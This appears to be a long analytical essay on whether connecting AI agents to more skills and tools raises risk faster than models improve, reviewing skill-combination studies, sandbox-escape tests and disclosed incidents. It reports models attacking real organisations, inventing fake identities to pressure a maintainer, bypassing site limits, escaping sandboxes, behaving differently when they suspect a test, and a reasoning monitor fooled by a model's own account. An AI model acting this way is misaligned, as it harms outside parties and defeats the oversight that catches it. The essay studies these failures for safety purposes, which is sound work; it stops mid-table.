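Her warning that superintelligence could follow within a year depends on the acceleration continuing to build. Suppose an index that used to gain 14 points a year gains 28 this year. Over the next two years, it will gain 28 points each year if the speedup was a single step, but 56 and then 112 if the pace doubles every year. One year at the faster pace doesn't show which is happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend,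 but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### What the Epoch index leaves out

Longer records show fast growth but not a steadily rising growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, found that the length of the tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. This is a constant growth rate, and it produced a more than thousandfold increase. Spending on AI also grew rapidly over those years, so even this record does not show that each unit of effort achieved more.

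Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, five points above the previous record. A five-point gain would have taken about four months at the earlier pace. This is some sign of acceleration, but a single release can be above the trend without changing it.

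The index cannot show how much of the rise came from integration, because it combines benchmark scores that each depend on the model, the harness (the program around the model) and the token budget. A 14-point rise could come entirely from better models, or nine points could come from models and five from harnesses. Running old models in new harnesses would help separate these contributions, but it would still miss techniques that developers have since trained into the models, such as step-by-step reasoning.

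## Can safe parts make an unsafe system?

The safety of an AI system, like its benchmark score, depends on more than the model. Engineers who study accidents reached this view long before AI agents existed. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the principle from Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011): "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Reliability engineers try to prevent part failures, while Leveson's field, system safety, also covers accidents in which every part meets its specification but their interactions cause harm.

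Suppose a company's invoice assistant has one component that pays any bill under $10,000 without human approval, and another that splits large bills into monthly instalments. Together, they can pay a $60,000 bill in twelve instalments of $5,000 without anyone approving it. Testing each component more thoroughly on its own would not reveal the problem, because each works as intended. The company would need a rule for the whole system, such as "a person approves every bill over $10,000", and to test the connected components against it.

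*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, starting with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The invoice assistant shows why it is not sufficient. It is not necessary either, because an assistant that crashes every other day does no harm if it always stops before paying. Dobbe's own example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Developers can correct the model for bias, but officers who already over-police some neighbourhoods may still make more arrests there. If developers then retrain the model on those arrests, the bias returns.

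A component's safety record may also not carry over when it is reused in a new system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, and Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

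Kroll and colleagues hold that an AI model's good scores on safety and alignment benchmarks are necessary for responsible design, but that they describe a component and cannot establish that a system containing it is safe. This leaves open how often safe components combine into a dangerous system.

### Two harmless capabilities and a forbidden one

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states the principle mathematically. It uses a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each stating which capabilities together make another one available. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything a system can reach from that set by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

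The central example has three capabilities and one rule. Let u be reading private files, v sending data to outsiders, and f leaking private files, which is forbidden. The rule is that u and v together make f available. Then

cl({u}) = {u}

cl({v}) = {v}

cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}

A component with only capability u passes a safety check, and so does one with only capability v, but the system that contains both fails. This could not happen if every rule needed just one capability, because anything the combined system could reach could already be reached by one of its parts alone.

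Spera accepts that the mathematics is simple and that logicians and security researchers already knew of similar effects. The theorem proves that checking components separately cannot guarantee a safe system when such joint rules exist. It does not show that a dangerous combination is likely, or that a system which can reach f will ever do so. Because the theorem counts a system as unsafe if it can reach f at all, almost every office computer would be unsafe, since it can both open confidential files and send email.

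The same example contradicts another of the paper's theorems. Spera claims that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. But adding v to an empty set makes only v available, while adding it to a set that already contains u makes both v and f available. The gain rises from 1 to 2, as it does with any strong complement. The proof fails because it assumes that every closure has diminishing returns, but only some kinds do.

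This error undermines a practical recommendation. Spera argues that a builder who always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain will get at least 63% of the best possible result. Suppose that u and v unlock ten further capabilities, but only together, while x and y each unlock one on their own. A builder who can add only two and chooses this way picks x and y and ends up with four capabilities. Choosing u and v would have given twelve, so the builder gets only 33% of the best result.

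The paper also overstates the difficulty of one kind of safety check. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one member. Spera claims that recognising one is coNP-complete, which would mean that there is almost certainly no fast general method. But a program can check a set of k capabilities by calculating only k + 1 closures, one for the whole set and one with each member left out, and the paper gives a fast way to calculate a closure. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long because there may be a huge number of them. Neither mistake affects the three-capability example, which anyone can check by hand.

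To find out how common joint rules are, Spera examined 900 records of AI tool use from two public collections. Of these, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other). Most such steps are probably harmless. In the paper's example, an assistant needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The figure shows that the structure behind the theorem is common in practice, but it doesn't measure how often that structure leads to danger.

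An automated rule identified many of the joint steps, and a single team processed both collections. The paper lists two more collections for a replication, but the results are still pending. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and the paper lists a provisional patent on its methods, so the company could profit if builders saw such checks as essential. That is a reason to want independent figures, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

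### How many pairs of skills are risky?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for risky pairs among real agent skills. Their method, SkillReact, assigns each skill up to eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network or starting other programs. It then checks for ten forbidden patterns, each a combination of two or three capabilities. A skill is "individually safe" if it matches none of the patterns. A pair is a candidate risk if both skills are individually safe but their combined capabilities match a pattern.

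| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Skills collected from ClawHub | 1,520 |
| Individually safe skills | 651 |
| Possible pairs of those skills | 211,575 |
| Pairs flagged as candidates | 47,075 (22.25%) |
| Estimated risky pairs after a human audit | about 8,600 (4%) |

The 22.25% figure is a deliberate overestimate. SkillReact finds capabilities by searching for telltale words and code, so a skill whose instructions include "no API keys needed" can look as if it handles keys. Wang and colleagues therefore had a person audit a sample of 20 hits per pattern from the 78,878 that the flagged pairs produced. A pair counts as one hit for each pattern it matches.

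The auditor judged a hit genuine if both skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible. After weighting each pattern by how often it occurred, the team estimated that 18.2% of the hits, or about 14,400, were genuine (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

If the share of flagged pairs that are genuinely risky is the same as the share of hits that are genuine (18.2%), then about 4% of all pairs are risky, since 22.25% of pairs are flagged. The true figure is lower if genuine hits are concentrated in pairs that match several patterns. It would be 6.8% if every genuine hit belonged to a different pair.

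The estimate also depends heavily on one pattern, reading files combined with sending data out, which accounts for 43% of all hits. The auditor upheld only two of the 20 sampled hits of this pattern. Upholding two more would have raised the overall share of genuine hits from 18.2% to about 22.5%. A single auditor made these judgments after seeing two AI models' ratings, and agreed with the models in all 159 cases where they agreed with each other. A second auditor who had not seen those ratings might have reached a different figure.

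More than half of the original skills (869 of 1,520) matched a forbidden pattern on their own, so on this measure a single skill often gives an agent as much access as a risky pair. A coding agent that can run any command can usually read files and use the network before anyone installs a skill. In such an agent, two skills may together match a forbidden pattern without letting the agent do anything new.

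### Is the danger in the combination or the model?

To test this, Wang and colleagues sent six models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu the same harmful request three times each, changing only the skills described in the models' instructions.

| Skills installed | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of a flagged pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
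| Flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills, and the flagged pair made no more difference than two unrelated skills. With only 18 trials per row, the differences between 11 and 12 are not meaningful, and it is unclear why compliance was higher without skills. The models had no tools in this control, so the test measured only what they wrote.

The choice of model mattered far more. Each of the six models faced flagged pairs in nine trials. Three complied every time, while the most cautious complied fully once. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on three Claude models that did have tools. Haiku 4.5 issued commands for the whole harmful task in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the first step in eight and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

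This doesn't refute Leveson's principle. In an agent, nearly everything that passes from one skill to another goes through the model, so a model that refuses a dangerous step acts as a check on the whole system. The control also covers only cases where a user openly asks for something harmful. Combining skills would matter more when nobody asks for harm but one skill's output leads the model to misuse another.

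*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested that case in simulated environments. In one set of 150 scenarios, one skill could find something, such as a device or an account, and another could act on it. The request described an ordinary task and did not tell the model to combine the skills harmfully. Averaged over nine models, harm occurred in 33.6% of trials with both skills, 1.4% with only the acting skill and none with only the finding skill.

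The contrast is partly a result of the scoring. A trial counted as harmful only if the acting skill changed what the other skill had found, so the finding skill alone could never produce a harmful trial. The differences between models are more informative. With both skills installed, Claude Opus 4.5 caused no harm, while DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials. Newer models were not always safer, since GPT-5.5 caused harm in 48.1% of trials, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.4.

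In another test, Xie and colleagues asked five models to install a harmful skill, either on its own or after a review skill had endorsed it. This test avoids the scoring problem because the harmful outcome was possible with or without the review skill.

| Model | Installed without endorsement | Installed after endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
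| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5% | 98% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 installed the harmful skill every time in this test, although it caused no harm when it had both the finding and the acting skill and an ordinary request. A model can therefore resist one kind of combination and fail completely on another. The test also shows how an added safety check can make a system less safe, if the model stops checking for itself because a review was favourable.

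The two studies suggest that combining skills adds little risk when a user asks directly for harm and the model is willing to help. It can add much more when the model would refuse a harmful step in isolation but accepts it because of another skill's output.

### Why another study found far fewer risky combinations

Li and colleagues found 612 insecure combinations among 13,598 skills that ClawHub's security review had labelled clean. Their program links two skills only if information can plausibly pass from one to the other. This requires that the model can read the first skill's output and supply the second's input, that their data types are compatible, and that the skills' own files contain evidence for all this. The program then looks for routes by which private data or untrusted content could reach a forbidden operation, and an AI model discards routes that no sensible task would follow.

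The team tried all 612 combinations on an isolated network, using three agent harnesses with three models each. On average, 79.2% of attempts succeeded, with up to two runs allowed per attempt. The results depended on the pairing of model and harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exploitable in 92% of cases in the OpenClaw harness but 65% in Hermes, while GPT-5.5 was exploitable in 51% in OpenClaw and 83% in Hermes. Ranking these two models by a safety test in one harness would therefore have given the wrong order for the other harness.

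Li and colleagues also ran one case with and without the second skill. The agent sent confidential data to an outsider with both skills installed and refused when the researchers removed the second. Wang and colleagues' control had the opposite result, but this is a single case, and here the user's request was innocent and the harmful content came from outside.

The two counts of risky combinations seem irreconcilable at first. The table treats each of the 612 combinations as a pair, although some may involve more than two skills.

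| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skills considered safe | 651 | 13,598 |
| Possible pairs | 211,575 | about 92.4 million |
| Risky combinations | about 8,600 (estimated) | 612 (found) |
| Rate | 1 in 25 | 1 in 151,000 |

Someone with ten randomly chosen skills has 45 pairs of skills. At the first rate, nearly two of those pairs would be risky, while at the second, almost certainly none would be.

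Most of the difference comes from what the studies count. Wang and colleagues count pairs that together have what is needed to cause harm, whether or not anything would pass between them. Li and colleagues count only the routes their search found that met strict conditions. For each output of a skill, their program keeps a limited number of links to other skills, and it stops after finding a set number of routes for each kind of harm. They don't claim to have found every insecure combination.

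The team's own comparisons suggest that the full method missed many exploitable combinations. Among 1,062 popular skills, it found 13 candidates. When the team dropped the requirement that the model can see the first skill's output, it found 126, and 40% of the attempts to exploit them succeeded. That is roughly 50 working combinations, so the requirement had excluded real risks along with false alarms.

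A much looser method, which matched skills by broad risk labels, produced 829,462 links among the same popular skills. Li and colleagues tested a random 500 of these links with one model, and 41% worked in Hermes but only 1.6% in another harness, OpenCode. Even at the lower rate, about 13,000 of all the links would work, a thousand times the 13 that the full method found. This extrapolation rests on only eight successes, and the same two skills can have more than one link, but it suggests that 612 is a count of confirmed examples rather than an estimate of the total.

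The 4% from Wang and colleagues better indicates how many pairs deserve a closer look, while the 612 are better evidence that reviewed skills can lead real agents into harm. Neither figure measures a user's chance of being harmed, which also depends on which skills people install together, whether an attacker targets them, and how the model and harness respond.

The 612 combinations are also weaker evidence against checking components than they seem. A second scanner, from Cisco, flagged at least one skill in 522 of them (85%) and rated every skill safe in only 84. A stricter review of individual skills would therefore have given some warning about most of the combinations, though it would not have shown which other skills made the flagged one dangerous.

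### When a test reached the real internet

All these studies ran in controlled settings, but in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity test in which the model had to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured and left the connection open.

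Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

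In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and at first described them as closer to operational failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had pursued their task recklessly.

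Anthropic found evidence for this by rerunning parts of the tests with altered information. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed it to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this.

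The open connection was necessary for the harm. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended. But the models' conduct was also necessary, since a model that stopped at signs of a real target would have done little or no damage. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

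Suppose these rates also held on the real internet. The table shows how often the test would cause real harm.

| | Mythos 5 | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Open connection | 80% | 30% |
| Isolated test | 0% | 0% |

If the testers close the connection first, the rate falls from 80% to zero, and replacing the model afterwards makes no difference. If they replace the model first, the rate falls by 50 points, and closing the connection removes the other 30. The model's share of the blame is therefore either zero or five-eighths, depending on which change comes first. The two causes produced the harm jointly, like u and v in Spera's example, and no single percentage divides the blame between them.

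The incidents differ from Leveson's purest cases because some parts did not work as intended. The test environment had a fault, and Anthropic judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. Other conditions contributed. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and their instructions did not say which systems they were allowed to attack.

Isolation is the more dependable remedy for a test because it works however the model behaves. It is less useful for products, since many agents need a connection to do their job. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The conduct therefore did not depend on a misconfiguration. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in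 ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack, but it is judging its own models and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. The safeguards that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. But a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor failed for much the same reason as the models that accepted a favourable review in Xie and colleagues' test. A check adds little protection if it relies on the judgement of the component it is supposed to check.

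## Can integration raise risk faster than the parts improve?

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a reckless model and an open connection caused harm together. Developers have since made models better behaved, but they have also connected them to many more tools. Whether risk is growing "faster" than the parts improve depends on what the word means. It could mean any of these:

- Hazardous combinations outnumber new parts, so 100 new skills create more than 100 new hazardous combinations.
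- One new connection changes a system's expected harm by a larger factor than a new model does.
- Expected harm rises between model releases, because people connect the same models to more things.

Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a registry could contain more hazardous pairs of skills than individual skills, but no one would be worse off if nobody installed those pairs together.

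### Do hazardous combinations outnumber new parts?

Wang and colleagues estimated that about 4.05% of pairs of individually safe skills are risky. If that rate holds as a registry grows, n safe skills contain

0.0405 × n(n − 1)/2

risky pairs. The 651 safe skills in the study give about 8,600, and twice as many skills would give about 34,300, so doubling the skills quadruples the risky pairs. A skill added to the original 651 creates about 26 new risky pairs, while one added to 1,302 creates about 53. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 6.1%, but the quadrupling doesn't depend on it.

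This supports the claim for a registry as a whole, as long as new skills resemble the old ones. But the number of useful pairs follows the same formula. If 1% of pairs are especially useful together, their number also quadruples, so the ratio of risky to useful pairs stays the same.

Nobody installs a whole registry, so a user's own collection matters more. The table assumes that users pick safe skills at random.

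| Skills installed | Pairs | Expected risky pairs | Chance of at least one, if pairs are independent | Chance of at least one, if a few skills cause all the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.4 | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 1.8 | 84% | 19% |
| 20 | 190 | 7.7 | over 99% | 34% |

In the last column, just over 2% of skills are risky in combination with any other skill, and all other pairs are safe. The expected number of risky pairs is the same as when pairs are independent, but the risk is concentrated: most users with ten skills have no risky pairs, and a minority have nine or more. Real skills probably fall between these two cases, because a skill that sends data over the internet can be risky with many skills that read private files.

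Real users also don't choose skills at random, so assuming they do could overstate or understate the risk. The study's most detailed example is a popular skill for Apple's Notes app, with 1,302 installs. Together with certain other skills, it has everything needed to download a program and run it. The 62 partner skills with install figures total only 706 installs, so at most 706 users could have the Notes skill and one of these partners, and the actual number is probably much lower. But people also install skills that work well together. An accountant who wants one skill to read invoices and another to email them has chosen a pair that can leak data.

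Many installed pairs never run in the same task. If only one pair in ten ran together, a user with ten skills would have on average about 0.2 risky pairs in use, instead of 1.8.

Counting pairs also makes the hazards look more varied than they are. Wang and colleagues define only ten forbidden patterns. If a user's combined skills can already read private files and send data out, another skill that sends data adds more risky pairs but may add no new kind of harm. For an individual user, hazards may therefore plausibly grow faster than the number of skills while the collection is small, but the growth should slow as it comes to cover most of the patterns.

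### Hazard, readiness and exposure

A risky pair harms nobody until a model uses it in a harmful way. A simple way to include this is to write

expected harm per year = H × P × E

Expected harm per year is H × P × E. H is the reachable hazard, the average damage if the system takes a harmful step that its connections allow. P is the model's readiness, the chance that it takes such a step when it has the opportunity. E is exposure, the number of such opportunities in a year. If the hazard grows by half and exposure doubles, readiness must fall to a third of its old level to keep expected harm from rising. If readiness stays the same, expected harm triples.

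Anthropic has measured something close to readiness. AI agents often work in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace that should limit them to certain files, tools and networks. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish, such as a file, a password or a simulated internet service. The test covers 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may stress urgency, but they never ask the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside.

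In sandbox tests of this kind, Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Improving the component lowered the risk by a factor of about 13 without any change to the sandbox.

The next table applies these rates to an imaginary office assistant. The rates are much too high for ordinary work, because they come from scenarios designed to be tempting, but they show how the factors offset each other.

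| System | Damage per harmful step (H) | Chance the model takes it (P) | Opportunities a year (E) | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10,000 | 39% | 10 | $39,000 |
| Better-behaved model | $10,000 | 3.1% | 10 | $3,100 |
| Better model, used 13 times as much | $10,000 | 3.1% | 130 | $40,300 |
| Better model that can also make payments | $200,000 | 3.1% | 10 | $62,000 |
| Original model, connection removed | $0 | 39% | 10 | $0 |

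The better model makes the assistant much safer, but heavier use or access to payments can cancel the improvement. Adding skills could do the same. If the hazard grew in proportion to the number of pairs of skills, a user who went from ten skills to about 34 would be back at the original level of risk.

The factors can also affect one another. A company that trusts its new model may well give it more permissions, which raises the hazard. Better models can also raise the hazard without extra permissions. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at escaping a sandbox and can take more serious actions once outside. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Improving the parts therefore lowers risk only if their behaviour improves by more than their ability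 to do damage increases.

### How far to trust the sandbox results

The size of the improvement depends on what counts as misbehaviour. 杨 reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. The improvement was mostly in what they did next. They used outside resources without a reasonable claim to permission in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. This measure appears to be stricter than the one behind the 39% and 3.1%, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed.

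Another concern is that the newer models may behave well because they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a separate set of Anthropic's behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did. The figure for earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

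A rough calculation suggests that test awareness at the level found in the audits, 43%, would explain less than half of the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never uses outside resources when it suspects a test, and otherwise uses them 39% of the time, like Mythos 5. If it suspected a test in 43% of the scenarios, the overall rate would be about 22%. To bring the rate down to 3.1%, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of them. But a weakened sandbox with a password just outside may look more like a test than the situations in the audits did, so awareness could explain more of the fall.

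### Does a new connection matter more than a better model?

AISI tested Mythos 5 and other models with the same real internet access, which allows a comparison between them. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs and found ten in which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In one, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

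Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these runs came from Mythos 5, which made 43 in total. If those 43 are among the 122, the other models misbehaved in one of their 79 runs.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| All other models | 79 | 1 | 1.3% |

With the same connection, the rate varied by a factor of about 16 depending on the model. But none of the ten runs could have affected anyone outside without the connection, and AISI accepts that its configuration partly enabled the behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

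Changes to the system around a model can also make it much safer. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried three measures on the models in the sandbox test. They described the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions, gave the model tools for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, and used a program called auto mode to check each action before it ran. 杨 reports that with the description alone, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. With all three measures, unauthorised use of outside resources fell from 25.8% to 0.1% for Mythos 5, and to zero for the five other models tested.

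Mythos 5 with these measures therefore misused outside resources less often than the newest models did without them. Here, better integration reduced risk more than a better model did. The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because Anthropic had used the same test to tune auto mode. Anthropic also warns that such measures do not replace fixing the sandbox.

Connections plausibly matter more than models when they make a new kind of harm possible. This is doubtful for other connections, and these results do not support it as a general rule. An isolated agent's first route to the internet clearly matters more than the choice of model, because the agent previously posed no hazard outside the sandbox. A tenth search tool probably matters much less.

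### Must a defender exclude every bad combination?

One argument that integration raises risk faster than the parts improve is that defenders have a harder task than builders. A builder needs to find only one combination that works, while a defender has to exclude every combination that could do serious harm. If 1% of pairs are useful, a builder who tries pairs at random finds a useful one after about 100 attempts on average. If a registry has 8,600 risky pairs and a reviewer catches each with 99.9% probability, the reviewer misses about nine on average and has roughly a one in 5,000 chance of catching them all. An attacker's task is as easy as a builder's, because finding one of the missed pairs is enough.

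The argument is weaker when many bad combinations depend on the same capability. Wang and colleagues found that when they removed outgoing network access from their scan, the share of pairs flagged fell from 22.25% to about 1.7%. This is only a rough guide to the effect of blocking the network, because the removal also changed which skills counted as individually safe. Still, a defender might prevent most of these leaks by controlling outgoing network access, without knowing which pairs would have caused them. For example, an accounting agent could be allowed to contact only the company's bank and its known suppliers. Blocking the network completely would be much more disruptive, since about 70% of the skills in the study appeared to use it.

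Wang and colleagues also propose a check that runs whenever a user installs a skill. It adds the new skill's capabilities to those already present and compares the combined set with the ten forbidden patterns. If the new skill completes a critical pattern, the check blocks it; if the pattern is less serious, the check warns the user. This takes less than a millisecond even with all 1,520 skills installed, because the check doesn't have to test every pair. But it can find only the patterns on its list, and it relies on the same crude scan, in which about four out of five hits were false alarms. With too many false alarms, users may start to ignore real warnings.

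Builders can also remove a connection after it causes trouble, without needing a new model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. AISI has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

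This remedy has limits. Builders have to notice the problem first, and one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed happened in January 2026 but was not identified until August. Removing a connection also gets harder once people depend on it, as the withdrawal of left-pad showed. And a company that sells a web research agent cannot simply disconnect it from the web.

Models can also create connections that nobody chose. In some of the October cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In a more serious case that OpenAI disclosed in July, several of its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems, according to Anthropic. A builder's list of approved connections may therefore understate what a capable model can reach.

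### Would separate services be safer than one agent?

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case that modular AI could be safer. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many separate AI services could together provide a very wide range of abilities, without any single agent pursuing long-term goals of its own. Each service would have a defined task and limited time and resources. For a large project, some systems could propose plans, others could look for flaws in them, and people could choose among the results. Drexler thought that differences between the systems and limits on their communication would make it hard for them to work together against their users.

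Suppose a company splits its invoice assistant into three services. The first reads invoices and returns only a supplier, an amount and a date. The second matches these to an order, and the third can pay only approved suppliers. If an attacker hides instructions in an invoice, the reading service may follow them, but it cannot make a payment, and the matching service never receives the invoice's full text. The attacker can still get a wrong amount into the system, so the payment service needs its own checks. Even so, the attacker can do much less harm than if one model could read everything and pay anyone.

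The main objection is that competition rewards joining the services together. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves will be more useful and economically valuable than tools that wait for a person. If a customer emails to change a paid order, a general agent can read the email, alter the order and refund the difference. Three narrow services would need a new interface or an employee to pass information between them.

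The market for skills fits this objection fairly well. Anthropic recommends one general agent with many skills over a collection of custom agents, and such an agent typically puts every skill's output into the same context. Skills are modular in that people can install and replace them separately, but they lack the barriers that Drexler's safety argument relies on.

Builders could restore some of those barriers without giving up the general agent. Wang and colleagues point to a method that attaches permissions to data. If a file may be read but not sent, any summary made from it carries the same restriction, whichever skill handles it next. Combining skills can then reduce, but never expand, what the system may do with the data.

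Drexler's case is strong as an engineering principle but weaker as a prediction of what companies will build. A useful test would give the same office work to a set of restricted services and to one general agent, then compare the harm done and the work completed.

### Does risk rise while the models stay the same?

Between releases, a model's tendency to do harm in similar situations stays roughly constant, so expected harm rises if the product of reachable hazard and exposure rises. Exposure has almost certainly grown. Tool requests from ChatGPT users rose steeply between January and August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. But most of those requests gave the model no opportunity to do harm, and companies released new models during those months, so the increase is weak evidence about harm from any one model.

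Integration can also make a system safer without changing the model itself, as the measures added around Mythos 5 did. A company that adds ten connections and a good check on each action may end up with less risk than before. Risk may plausibly rise between model releases, but this is untested because nobody has published an incident rate for the same model over time.

Official risk ratings cannot fill the gap, because they can change when evaluators learn something new. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The open connections behind those incidents had already existed for months, so the rating rose later than the risk itself.

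Unusually, Anthropic disclosed how many records it searched for incidents as well as how many incidents it found. It first reviewed roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic reports that, after finding a fourth incident this search had missed, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents, or one per 120 million transcripts, and no others as serious.

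These two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, mainly because most of the transcripts in the wider search came from other kinds of work. Neither applies to customers, whose agents have different tasks, connections and safeguards. To compare risk over time, researchers would need to know how many tasks each model performed, what it was connected to, what permissions it had, and how many incidents occurred and how severe they were. For skills, they would also need to know which ones people install together, and registries that count installs of each skill separately do not show this.

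Serious incidents are also too rare to reveal a trend quickly. If a model had four in one half-year and eight in the next, with equal use, chance could easily explain the difference, but it would be very unlikely to explain a rise from 40 to 80. Near misses would accumulate faster. In the sandbox test, the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in less than 2%. If companies recorded both kinds of event for each model and each set of connections, they might detect a rise in risk before it led to many serious incidents.

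## How can a forecast count integration separately from model progress?

A company that upgrades its agent often changes the model and the harness at about the same time, so it records success rates only before and after both changes. To separate their effects, it also has to run the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new one.

### Testing all four combinations

The tester chooses a set of tasks and a budget for each task, and keeps both fixed. A budget in dollars shows what a buyer gets for the money. A budget in tokens shows how efficiently a harness uses a model, though a token from the new model may cost more. Neither harness should have been tuned on the test tasks.

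Here is an invented example:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
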